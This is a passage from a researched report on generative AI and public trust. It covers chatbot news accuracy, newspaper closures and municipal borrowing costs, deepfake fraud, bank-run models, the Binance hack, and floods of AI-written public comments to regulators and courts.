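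Some users got much worse answers. Average accuracy was 79% in Hindi, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. This was apparently because chatbots answering in Hindi often relied on English sources that reported different details. These chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. When the researchers added a false detail to a question, as a user who misremembers a story might, accuracy dropped to between 19% and 70%. One chatbot accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

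Over 70% of errors occurred because the chatbot found the wrong page or nothing relevant. When it found a correct source, it nearly always answered correctly. Reporting by small outlets would be harder to find than the BBC's, so accuracy on local news is probably lower.

Chatbots may still be better than the search engines people used before. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test of both by the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries shown above search results did worse than the chatbots.

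In the Reuters Institute's survey, 44% of people who use AI chatbots trusted news from them, compared with 17% of people who don't. Chatbot users who click through to a source are also more likely than search or social media users to be checking something. This checking fits Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's argument that doubts about AI protect publishers, and such visits may become rarer as the answers improve.

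### What happened when local newspapers closed

In *Financing dies in darkness?*, Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020) studied what happened to the borrowing costs of American local governments when newspapers closed. Cities and counties borrow by selling bonds, mostly to local investors, who demand more interest if they think lending is risky. According to Brookings, an American research institute, the study compared counties with three or fewer local papers before and after a closure, using data from 1996 to 2015.

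In the three years after a closure, interest rates on new bonds rose by 5.5 basis points, or 0.055 percentage points. The rise was 10.6 basis points for revenue bonds, which governments repay from a particular project's income and which leave more room for misusing money.

A declining local economy could both kill a newspaper and make lenders nervous, so Gao and colleagues tested for this in several ways:

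- They compared each county with a neighbour of similar population that kept its own newspaper. Rates rose by 7.3 basis points more where the paper had closed, although a regional downturn would probably have hit both counties.
- They compared counties with few and many newspapers. A closure raised rates by 10.3 basis points where there were few papers and had no significant effect where there were many.
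- They used the spread of Craigslist, a website for classified advertisements. Its arrival in an area made a closure about 10 percentage points more likely by taking advertising from newspapers, but gave lenders no direct reason to charge local governments more. The closures it caused raised rates by four to six basis points.

The third test is valid only if Craigslist affected borrowing costs through newspapers and in no other way. Together, the tests are strong evidence that newspaper closures caused at least part of the increase in those costs.

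Gao and colleagues put the extra cost of an average bond issue at $650,000. They multiplied $65 million by ten basis points and by ten years, so the estimate applies to a rise near the top of their range. At 5.5 basis points, the same calculation gives about $360,000.

Closures also raised the share of a county's total wages going to government employees by 1.3 percentage points, worth $1.4 million in the median county, and increased the annual deficit by about $53 per resident. Governments became more likely to refinance their debts in ways that usually lose money. Interest rates rose only on uninsured bonds, where investors bear the loss if a government fails to pay. Lenders' loss of trust therefore seems to have reflected a real decline in how trustworthy these governments were.

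This is the best evidence in this area that poorer information can lower governance capacity. The effect doesn't run through citizens' trust in government, which Gao and colleagues didn't measure. Craigslist is the closest parallel with AI because it damaged public information by taking newspapers' advertising revenue, without publishing false news. If AI answers close a county's last newspaper in the same way, a similar rise in borrowing costs is plausible. The results for counties with many papers suggest that losing one of several competing outlets would do much less harm.

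AI's effect may differ in size from that of newspaper closures. AI may shrink newsrooms gradually instead of closing them, and it can help the remaining reporters, or lenders themselves, read council minutes and budgets. Gao and colleagues found that closures had much the same effect in states with high and low internet use, so easier access to information through the internet did not replace local reporters. AI can do more with documents than a search engine could in 2015, but someone still has to obtain the documents that officials don't want to release.

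### Wider access and an older decline

AI gives many people better access to news. Of those who use chatbots for news, 42% told the Reuters Institute that they ask follow-up questions, 34% that they get summaries and 30% that they use chatbots to make news easier to understand. A third said translation into their preferred language was one reason they use them. In Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, asking a chatbot to assess a news source is among the most common uses.

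These benefits match the efficiency channel in Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, and they could outweigh the effect of lost visits for some time. But they go disproportionately to people who already follow the news. Weekly use is 19% among people extremely interested in news and 7% among those not very interested. A translation or summary also needs an original report, so better access can't make up indefinitely for a decline in reporting.

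News was in trouble long before generative AI. The circulation of American local newspapers fell by 27% between 2003 and 2014, and the number of reporters covering state governments fell by 35%. AI therefore didn't cause most of the loss in reporting so far, and some of the losses it now appears to cause would have happened anyway. But the earlier decline makes further losses more dangerous, because more places now have only one newspaper or none.

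### Paying for reporting

One response is to let publishers withhold their work. On 3 June 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers opt out of AI Overviews and other AI search features without losing their place in ordinary results. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google will offer the controls worldwide. *英國要求Google提供AI Overviews獨立退出權限* (陳, 2026), from the Taiwanese technology site iThome, adds that Google has nine months to comply, must link clearly to the sources of its AI answers, and must publish a compliance report every six months. The regulator hopes the opt-out will also help publishers negotiate payment.

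A publisher that opts out alone gains little, because Google can still write a summary from other sites and readers will still stop at the summary. Being cited in the summary doesn't help much either. In a later article on their experiment, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside the summaries produced only about 8% of all clicks. Blocking AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, may also reduce a publisher's traffic. About 75% of top news publishers had blocked them, and their recorded weekly visits fell by 7% within six weeks of blocking, although the estimate for human visitors alone was too imprecise to be sure they fell.

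If many good publishers opt out together, they gain bargaining power, but AI answers get worse in the meantime. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) models this process, in which the best publishers block AI first and leave it with poorer material. About 25% of the thousand most popular websites restrict AI crawlers, compared with 10% of the top million.

Payment would address the lost revenue more directly. In the numerical example, publishers kept 60% of people's news time and intermediaries took 40%. If AI companies paid publishers half as much for each minute of that 40% as a direct visit earns, publishers' income would return to its original level of 80 (60 plus half of 40). The payments would have to grow with the amount of useful reporting a publisher adds, because a fixed annual sum would help a publisher survive but give it no reason to send another reporter to the council meeting.

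The British order doesn't require any payment. In *Study*, Stronach quotes the competition lawyer Tim Cowen, who objects that the order provides no "mechanism for monetisation" and that publishers struggle to work out what their content is worth to AI companies. Under voluntary licensing, large publishers can negotiate, but the county newspapers whose loss seems to do the most harm have little to bargain with. Agarwal and Sen add that licence fees could make publishers dependent on Google and don't replace the chance to turn a visitor into a subscriber.

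Copyright law could strengthen publishers' position, but it protects the wording of an article, not the facts in it. In the United States, fair use also allows some copying without permission, depending partly on whether the copy harms the market for the original. Agarwal and Sen's experimental finding that summaries replace visits may be relevant to market harm, but it doesn't show that a summary copies protected text or that any particular use is unlawful. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet argue that fair use was never designed to account for how copying affects the supply of information. They favour stronger protection for publishers, along with legal responsibility for spreading falsehoods to make lying more expensive.

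Regulators could also require search engines to place AI summaries lower on the page. Summaries placed there had no measurable effect on clicks, so the change might preserve visits to websites with little harm to users. However, Google chose where each summary appeared and may have put them lower in searches where people would have clicked anyway. An experiment that randomly varied their position would show whether moving them down preserves clicks.

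## Markets: false reports, fraud and runs on banks

After a local newspaper closed, investors had less information about the American county they were lending to, and they charged it more. Buyers, savers and employers have the same problem when they must pay before they can check what they are getting. A shopper can't test a kettle online, and a depositor can't inspect a bank's loans. They go ahead because they expect most sellers and banks to be honest, and because courts, regulators and public insurance funds can help if they are wrong.

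A loss of trust in markets also affects the state. If people buy less, tax revenue falls, and if they rush to withdraw their money from a bank, the authorities may have to step in. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, American regulators protected every depositor, which they first estimated would cost the deposit insurance fund $20 billion. A deep financial crisis also puts people out of work, and many of them blame politicians.

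### When buyers can't tell good from bad

The economist George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how a market can shrink even when many people want to trade. His main example was used cars, where the seller knows whether a car is a "lemon", or bad car, and the buyer doesn't. In the example given in Wikisum's study notes, *Akerlof*, owners of lemons will sell for $1,000 and owners of good cars for $2,000. Buyers would pay up to $1,200 for a lemon and $2,400 for a good car, so both kinds should find buyers.

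If half the cars are lemons and buyers can't tell which, a car is worth $1,800 to them on average. No owner of a good car will sell at that price. Buyers work this out, expect only lemons, and offer no more than $1,200.

With these numbers, owners of good cars stop selling once lemons exceed a third of the total. Buyers will pay $2,040 when 30% of the cars are lemons, so everything sells, but only $1,980 when 35% are. Out of 100 cars, 65 good ones then go unsold, and each sale would have left buyer and seller $400 better off between them. Akerlof argued that dishonesty costs more than the money cheats take, because it also drives out honest trade. Real markets rarely empty this suddenly, since quality varies by degrees and some owners have to sell at any price.

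Generative AI could push a market over such a threshold by adding bad sellers, because a fraudster can now set up a plausible shop in an afternoon. It could also make the signs buyers use to tell sellers apart less reliable. A hundred detailed product reviews in different voices used to require satisfied customers or a lot of work. If any seller can generate them, buyers can no longer use good reviews to tell a good kettle from a bad one, and have to treat both as average.

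The same reasoning applies to job applications. A carefully tailored cover letter used to take time, which made it some evidence of ability and interest. In a 2025 study of a large freelancing website, Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert found that employers valued tailored applications before AI writing tools arrived, but not afterwards. In their model of a market where written applications reveal nothing about ability, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These percentages come from a simulation built on real data, so they show how large the problem could become rather than its current size.

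Markets have defences, including the guarantees, brand names, chains and licences that Akerlof discussed. These give buyers a reason to trust a seller they can't judge. In the example, an owner could also pay a mechanic to certify a good car, which is worthwhile if the inspection costs less than the $400 to be gained from the sale. If forged certificates became common and a reliable inspection cost $500, the good cars would leave the market again. At $300 they would still sell, but the inspection would use up three-quarters of the gain, and a count of completed sales would not reveal that loss.

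Buyers' defences against fake reviews favour sellers who are already well known. A shopper who no longer believes reviews can buy from a big retailer that gives refunds, but a new and honest seller loses its easiest way to prove itself. AI can also help buyers, for example by comparing a car's advertisement with its repair history, so its net effect on a market depends on whether checking gets easier as fast as faking does.

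### The Pentagon photograph

On the morning of 22 May 2023, a fake photograph of smoke rising near the Pentagon spread from Facebook to Twitter. The Russian state network RT and the financial site ZeroHedge shared it with large audiences. So did an account whose blue check mark falsely suggested a connection with Bloomberg News, according to Dogwood's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market*. Shortly after 10 a.m., the S&P 500 share index fell about 0.3%. The Standard's *Bogus photo of explosion at Pentagon jolts stocks* describes this as possibly the first time an AI-generated image moved the market.

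The index recovered quickly. The county fire department announced just before 10:30 that there had been no explosion, and Kertscher's *Fake photo used in claim that the Pentagon was attacked* says local authorities had debunked the report within 20 minutes. The New Arab's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* says the disturbance lasted a few minutes, while the German broadcaster DW says prices were back to normal within a couple of hours. DW also puts the loss at about $500 billion, which is too high. The companies in the index were worth roughly $35 trillion at the time, so a 0.3% fall was about $105 billion.

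An older hoax had a larger effect with simpler technology. In April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency and reported explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 fell by nearly 1% and recovered within minutes. The report had no picture, but it came from an account that traders had good reason to believe. The comparison suggests that a trusted source can matter more than convincing fake evidence.

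Both hoaxes were easy to expose. People in Washington could see for themselves that the reports were false, one official statement was enough to correct them, and traders who knew the truth could make money by buying at the low price. False reports about a company's private accounts, or about a bank, would be much harder to disprove within hours.

### How a false rumour can ruin a sound bank

Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained in 1983 why a bank can fail even if nothing is wrong with its loans. Banks promise depositors their money at any time but lend most of it out for years. Suppose a bank owes 100 depositors $1,000 each and has $20,000 in cash and $90,000 in loans. It can pay everyone if borrowers have time to repay. If it has to sell loans quickly, it gets only 70 cents on the dollar.

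The bank can pay out 43 withdrawals and still cover the other 57 deposits. With 44, it has sold so many loans at a loss that the rest no longer cover what it owes. If everyone demands their money, the bank raises $83,000 and the last 17 people in the queue get nothing.

A depositor who expects 44 others to withdraw should therefore hurry to the bank, even if she knows the rumour they are reacting to is false. If she expects only a few to withdraw, she should do nothing. Either expectation comes true if enough people share it. This makes a bank rumour harder to correct than a fake photograph, because each depositor must believe the denial and expect other depositors to believe it too. A failing bank would also deny the rumour, so the bank's denial is weak evidence that it is sound.

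In Diamond and Dybvig's model, deposit insurance removes the reason to run, since insured depositors get their money back even if they are last in the queue. A bank can also stop a run by suspending withdrawals before it has to sell too many loans, though this hurts customers who need their money that day.

Most of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the $250,000 limit for federal insurance, and many belonged to technology start-ups whose founders and investors knew one another. Rising interest rates had cut the value of the bank's bonds, and on 8 March 2023 it announced a loss of about $1.8 billion from selling some of them. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of the total. According to Axios' *Twitter fueled run on Silicon Valley Bank, new paper finds* (2023), influential members of the start-up community had spread panic on Twitter. Averaged over 24 hours,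 the withdrawals came to more than $580 million every 20 minutes, which is how long it took to debunk the Pentagon photograph.

Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, measured how much Twitter users had discussed each American bank before the run of early 2023. The third of banks discussed most lost 6.6 percentage points more of their stock market value during the run than other banks did. Uninsured deposits and losses on bonds didn't explain the difference, though more discussion on Twitter made those weaknesses more damaging. Banks that were discussed more also lost more uninsured deposits in the first quarter of 2023. In hourly data, tweets predicted falls in bank share prices.

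The researchers measured how much people discussed each bank on Twitter before the run, so the panic can't have caused those differences. But the banks discussed most may also have had customers who were quicker to move money online or who shared news in private group chats. The study is good evidence that social media can speed up a run on a weak bank. It provides no evidence about AI, and it provides little about false rumours because Silicon Valley Bank's losses were real.

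### A survey about AI-made bank rumours

In February 2025, Say No to Disinfo, a British research company, and Fenimore Harper, a communications firm, published the best-known attempt to measure what AI might add to the risk of bank runs. They polled 500 UK residents about AI-generated claims that customers' money wasn't safe. Tech Monitor reports that 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money after seeing such content, and 27.2% said they were somewhat likely to. The firms calculated from these results that £10 of targeted advertising could shift up to £1 million in deposits.

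This calculation depends on people doing what they say they would do. Moving a current account takes more effort than ticking "extremely likely", because it means changing salary payments and bills. The firms projected that 1,000 advertisements would lead at least 405 people to act, which is two-thirds of the 60.8% who said they might. That would require almost everyone who scrolled past the advertisement to read it as attentively as a paid survey respondent. Deposit insurance at the time covered £85,000 per person at each bank, so most savers had no financial reason to withdraw their money. A poll about AI-made rumours also can't measure what AI contributed unless a comparison group sees a rumour written by a person.

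Say No to Disinfo, which works on disinformation, also had an interest in the study's result. Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025) reports the study's advice that banks improve their monitoring of disinformation. The study's warning may still be right, but the £1 million figure deserves very little weight.

There is better evidence that rumours can prompt some bank customers to act. In May 2019, WhatsApp messages claimed that Metro Bank, a British lender, was about to fail, and customers in west London queued to empty their safe-deposit boxes. The bank had recently admitted a serious accounting error, which made the rumour easier to believe, but it survived. AI could produce more of these messages, in more languages, and adapt them to each neighbourhood, but they would probably still work only if people already had reason to worry about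 the bank.

### Deepfake fraud and the cost of checking

Deepfakes already help criminals steal from companies and individuals. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call in which the chief financial officer and several colleagues were deepfakes. The employee had been suspicious of the original email, but seeing familiar faces on the call removed the doubt.

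The most detailed official loss figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. People reported losing $20.9 billion in 2025, including $893 million (4.3%) in complaints that mentioned AI.

| Type of crime | Total reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
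| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support scams | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| All internet crime | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Business email compromise is the category closest to the Arup fraud. A criminal poses as an executive or supplier, by email or with a cloned voice, and asks for a payment. AI-related losses in this category in all of 2025 were only slightly larger than Arup's single loss. Scams in which a caller imitates a relative in distress get a lot of publicity but accounted for just over $5 million.

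These figures are probably too low. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* explains that analysts counted a complaint as AI-related only if the victim mentioned AI, so the count misses fakes convincing enough to go unnoticed. Many victims also never file a complaint. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, adjusts for unreported crime and estimates AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is about seven times the FBI figure. The group's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's, so its adjustment accounts for victims who don't report but not for those who didn't recognise AI.

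The figures could also overstate AI's effect. Someone who lost savings to a fake trading site with an AI-made celebrity endorsement might have fallen for a site without one. The average loss in AI-related investment complaints was about $145,000, compared with $118,000 for all investment complaints. AI may make scams more profitable, or criminals may use it more on richer targets.

Comparisons over time are even harder. The FBI's tables for victims aged 60 and over have no figures for AI-related crime in 2023 and 2024 because the bureau did not yet record it. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, warned in November 2026 that scams involving AI had risen by almost 400% in a year. That could mean a few hundred more cases or many thousands, depending on the starting number. Professional Adviser's *FCA sounds alarm as AI investment scams rise nearly 400%*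 (2026) gives the average fraud victim's loss as £28,000. IBTimes UK's *What Is a Deepfake?* (2026) reports £1.28 billion in British payment fraud in 2025, but this figure covers all payment fraud, whether or not it involved AI.

None of these totals includes what honest people spend on checking. A company can stop most scammers who impersonate executives by calling the executive back on a number it already has. If it makes 20,000 payments a year and each call takes ten minutes of an employee's time at $40 an hour, the calls cost about $133,000 a year, even if no one tries to defraud it. Like the mechanic's inspection in Akerlof's market, the calls allow trade to continue but reduce what the parties gain from it.

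### The disputed case of Binance

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in what may be the largest theft ever from a financial institution. The FBI blamed North Korea. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said afterwards that AI was making hacking "so much easier" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). A commentator predicted many more such attacks (quoted in Sinkewicz, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, 2026).

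Binance's own investigation described mostly familiar hacking methods. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) recounts how an engineer who wanted an AI coding tool clicked a malicious advertisement in June and installed tampered software. Binance replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on its digital wallets. In September, a fake employer interviewed another engineer by text and set a test assignment that contained malicious code. In October, the hackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers.

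Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was the use of the victim's own AI. He said of the other steps, "None of it required a model." Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, agrees that there is no evidence that AI agents carried out the attack, but thinks the hackers' speed and their use of thousands of wallets to scatter the money suggest that they used AI to improve their methods. This is weak evidence, because ordinary programs can move cryptocurrency just as fast. Zhao also had a reason to blame AI, since a new and powerful threat makes a company's security failures look more forgivable. Segal's account fits the published facts better, though private use of AI to prepare the messages or the code would leave little trace.

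Whatever AI contributed to the theft, it tested market trust, and most customers stayed. Binance froze withdrawals for about 48 hours. By the following Monday, customers had withdrawn a net $4.72 billion, or 2.8% of the assets on the platform, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Binance says customers pulled net US$4.7 billion after hack* (2026). By then, the exchange had replaced about 95% of the stolen cryptocurrency from its own, emergency and insurance funds and promised to cover the losses (The Straits Times' *Binance details US$3.6 billion in net outflows after cyber theft*, 2026). Diamond and Dybvig's model helps explain why most customers stayed. Customers who expect full repayment gain nothing by leaving first, and an exchange that holds its customers' coins instead of lending them out, as a bank would, has to sell fewer assets at a loss to repay them. A smaller exchange without those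 reserves might have collapsed.

### From public trust to markets, and from markets to politics

People who trust others less invest less. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2008), in *Trusting the Stock Market*, found that trusting others raised the probability of buying shares by half of the sample's average. If 20% of people bought shares, that would be 10 percentage points. Among people who bought shares, those who trusted others put 3.4 percentage points more of their wealth into them. The researchers controlled for how much each person disliked risk and uncertainty. *Stock Market Literacy, Trust, and Participation* reports a similar link for trust in the stock market itself. A change of one standard deviation in that trust altered the probability of owning shares by about 17%, compared with 11% for the same change in knowledge of the market.

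Even a small suspicion of fraud can be enough to keep savers from investing. Suppose shares return 7% a year and a safe savings account returns 2%. A saver who sees a 5% chance each year of losing the whole investment to fraud would expect to earn more from the savings account, because 0.95 × 1.07 is less than 1.02. If AI-made scams raised that perceived risk from 1% to 5%, honest companies would find it harder to raise money, even from savers who had never encountered one.

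A large fraud can reduce trust in firms that had no part in it. Umit Gurun, Noah Stoffman and Scott Yonker found in 2018 that after the investment manager Bernard Madoff's scheme collapsed in 2008, people in the communities it had hit hardest moved money from other investment advisers into banks. AI-enabled fraud may do less to turn people against any particular profession, because it consists of thousands of smaller thefts by strangers rather than one enormous fraud tied to a famous name.

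Economic damage can then lower trust in government. *The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism* (Algan, Guriev and colleagues, 2017) compared European regions after the financial crisis. Unemployment across the European Union rose from 7% in 2007 to 11% in 2013, and it passed 20% in Greece and Spain. Trust in national and European political institutions fell more where unemployment rose more. The most extreme case was Greece, where people's trust in their government collapsed.

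A region might also lose jobs because its government was bad and distrusted. To account for this, Algan and colleagues used only the part of the rise in unemployment that followed from each region's earlier economic structure, especially its dependence on construction. Regions that had built heavily during the boom lost more jobs in the bust, for reasons that had little to do with how people felt about parliament in 2013. The results suggested that economic insecurity was a substantial cause of political distrust. The method would overstate the effect if the building boom had also exposed more corruption in those regions, as it did in parts of Spain.

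Europeans seem to have lost trust mainly in the politicians they blamed for rising unemployment. VoxEU's *The European trust crisis and the rise of populism* reports that the rise in unemployment was unrelated to distrust of the police or the United Nations and only weakly related to trust in other people. Distrust can also increase demand for regulation, as it did when confidence in American meat collapsed in 1906, so a market crisis doesn't always weaken the state.

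No AI-related episode so far has come close to causing unemployment on this scale. The $893 million in the FBI's figures is about $6 per American household, and even the $6.3 billion estimate is about $43. Savers haven't abandoned the stock market either. Gallup found that 58% of American adults owned shares in 2022 and 62% in 2025. Rising prices attract investors regardless of trust, so suspicion may still have grown somewhat. But the evidence so far fits brief shocks and higher checking costs much better than a lasting loss of trust in markets.

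A lasting loss of trust would probably appear first in places that stock indexes and national surveys don't cover. Shoppers might stop buying from sellers they hadn't heard of, or employers might hire only through people they already knew. Economists could look for this by tracking how long honest newcomers take to make their first sale or get their first job.

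## Public comments and petitions written by machine

Employers on one freelancing website stopped valuing tailored applications once AI could write them, and letters to public bodies may be losing value in the same way. Writing a careful objection to a proposed rule used to take an evening, so officials who received a hundred of them could infer that a hundred people cared enough to spend that time.

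Suppose 500 people in a town oppose a rule strongly enough to spend an hour on a letter, and 20,000, including those 500, would spend a minute. If AI cuts the time for a letter from an hour to a minute, the town hall may get 20,000 letters instead of 500. Opposition then seems to have grown forty-fold, although nobody has lied or changed their mind. Staff can't pick out the 500 who feel most strongly, because all the letters are equally well written. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that checking identities wouldn't help, since every letter comes from a real person.

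Readers also use length as a sign of substance. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of comments on American AI policy, excluded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages as unlikely to have much substance. Individuals wrote about 80% of these. A chatbot can now expand a one-sentence complaint to more than two pages in seconds.

### How an office gets congested

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call the result a congested bureaucracy. Many agencies have a legal duty to process whatever people send. In Britain, for example, anyone can ask to see public records under freedom of information law. According to the Information Commissioner's Office guidance *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, a request written by AI can be valid even if it cites cases that don't exist. Staff time is limited, and the use of AI doesn't reduce an agency's duty to process requests.

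Each group also has a reason to send more letters. Suppose two opposing groups each send 1,000 letters about a rule, and officials have time to read 1,000 in total, chosen at random. They read about 500 from each side. If one group sends 4,000 instead, officials read about 800 from that group and 200 from the other. If the other group then sends 4,000 too, each side is back to about 500, but officials now read one letter in eight instead of one in two. If either group then cut back alone, officials would read fewer of its letters and more of its opponent's.

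An overloaded office is likely to put up barriers, such as complicated forms, fees for faster handling, or a refusal to answer whole classes of letters. A company with lawyers can get past these, but a night-shift worker with one complaint may give up. Complicated forms are a particularly poor defence because AI is good at filling them in.

Even a modest rise in demand can cause long delays. Suppose a records office has 10 staff who each spend 33 hours a week on requests, and a request takes three hours. The office can finish 110 a week. Whenever more arrive, the backlog grows by the difference.

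| Requests per week | Hours per request | Requests staff can finish per week | Backlog after a year | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 110 | 0 | None |
| 120 | 3 | 110 | 520 | 4.7 weeks |
| 120 | 3.3 | 100 | 1,040 | 10.4 weeks |
| 183 | 3 | 110 | 3,796 | 34.5 weeks |

In the third row, requests also take 10% longer to handle, which doubles the backlog. This slowdown is realistic, because staff told the ICO that AI-written requests can be long, repetitive and hard to interpret.

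Hiring one extra employee may do little to reduce a backlog. In the second row, it would raise capacity to 121 requests a week and stop the backlog from growing, but the office would clear only one of its 520 old requests each week and need ten years to finish. With two extra employees, it would need about ten months.

### Floods before generative AI

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake (Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments*, 2021). Fake comments came from both sides. Marketing firms hired by large internet providers produced 8.5 million comments for repeal and received over $4 million, or roughly 50 cents a comment (Today's General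 Counsel's *AG Report*, 2021). Investigators found no evidence that the providers knew of the fraud. Another 7.7 million fake comments apparently came from a 19-year-old student (GovTech's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*).

The fake comments probably didn't decide the outcome, since the FCC's chairman had favoured repeal from the start, but they buried about four million other comments. Because the methods were crude, the data scientist Jeff Kao could link 1.3 million comments to a single template in which software had swapped synonyms. A chatbot could have given each of those comments its own argument, making the link harder to detect.

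Genuine submissions can also do damage when there are too many of them. After the 2020 presidential election, activists sent local election offices so many records requests that Maricopa County, Arizona, had to move staff from running elections to retrieving documents. Distrust of the count motivated many of the requests. This is a version of link 3, in which distrust lowers governance capacity, but here it did so by adding to officials' workload rather than by reducing tax revenue.

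In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether politicians' offices would treat AI-written letters differently from human-written ones. They sent about 35,000 emails to 7,200 American state legislators. Students wrote some of them, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the rest after training on the students' letters. The response rates differed by only about 2 percentage points, and on three of the six issues they didn't differ at all (Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*). The experiment shows that a model far weaker than today's could get replies nearly as often as students did. It doesn't show that the letters influenced anyone, because staff answer much of a legislator's mail.

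### Air-quality rules in California

The best-known recent case is the campaign against rules proposed by the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for 17 million people in Southern California. The rules would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. The district estimated that they would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Most of the district's agenda items attract fewer than ten comments, but more than 20,000 emails opposed these rules. The board then rejected them in June 2025 by 7 votes to 5.

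GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprinted Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The title claims more than the evidence shows. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using AI in this campaign. The Sierra Club, which supported the rules, nevertheless calls all 20,000 comments AI-generated in *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

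There is better evidence that some emails used people's names without permission. District staff contacted 172 supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two had sent their letters and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of unauthorised letters could be from about 15% to 95%. One email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that the district had written.

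It is also unclear whether the emails changed the result. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. Matt Klink, the consultant who hired CiviClick, said the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he said so in a sponsored article promoting his own campaign. The board was also under other pressure. LAist reports that a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue if the rules passed, and that manufacturers and utilities had lobbied against them for months. Almost 40 local governments also objected. The emails could still have been decisive, because the vote would have been reversed if two board members had switched sides.

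The San Francisco Bay Area had a similar dispute over gas water heaters. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a business group, the Bay Area Council, paid for at least 85 of the letters, which were sent by a software company that uses AI. Regulators' staff then recommended a one-year delay. Chevron gave the group about $150,000 in the same quarter, though the group wouldn't say what the money was for. Ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they hadn't sent the letters bearing their names. As at the FCC, the clearest wrongdoing was impersonation, which doesn't require AI.

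### Courts and complaint bodies in 2026

Courts keep better records of who uses them. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examines American federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share in which at least one side had no lawyer stayed around 11% for two decades, then rose to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of these cases reached 41,490, up from an average of 23,210 before 2023. *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (eDiscovery Today, 2026) reports another 29,323 for 2026 by May.

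Each case also creates more work. Cases without lawyers generated an average of 23.3 docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded steps) in their first 180 days, up from 16.9. There were also more of these cases, so their total entries per court rose 158%. The courts can't add judges themselves, because only Congress can create judgeships. So far, though, these cases haven't taken longer to finish.

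Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the increase in filings. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations. Filings began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT came out, household debt was growing, and federal agencies cut back on consumer and civil rights enforcement in 2025. It also notes that AI detectors are unreliable. Shah and Levy's detector flagged 18% of complaints in early 2026, up from 1% in 2023.

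Debt is a weak explanation for most of the rise. People who fall behind on payments usually become defendants, but the number of cases with only a self-represented defendant fell slightly, while those with only a self-represented plaintiff roughly doubled. The share of cases without lawyers had already risen to 14.5% in fiscal 2024, before the enforcement cuts. The detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT, so false alarms can't explain much of the increase. AI is probably a substantial cause, though the data can't show how large.

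Complaint bodies report similar growth. The Scottish Information Commissioner, who hears appeals when public bodies refuse records requests, received 1,084 appeals in 2025–26, up 83% from 593. The last row of the queue table uses this growth rate. The Commissioner's *New measure aims to protect FOI rights from danger of 'AI overload'* (2026) reports that two people sent 120 appeals in two months, apparently written entirely by AI. These appeals account for about a quarter of the year's increase. In Scottish Legal News' *Scottish Information Commisioner plans appeal cap after cases surge*, a Labour politician also blamed underfunding and public bodies' failure to follow the law.

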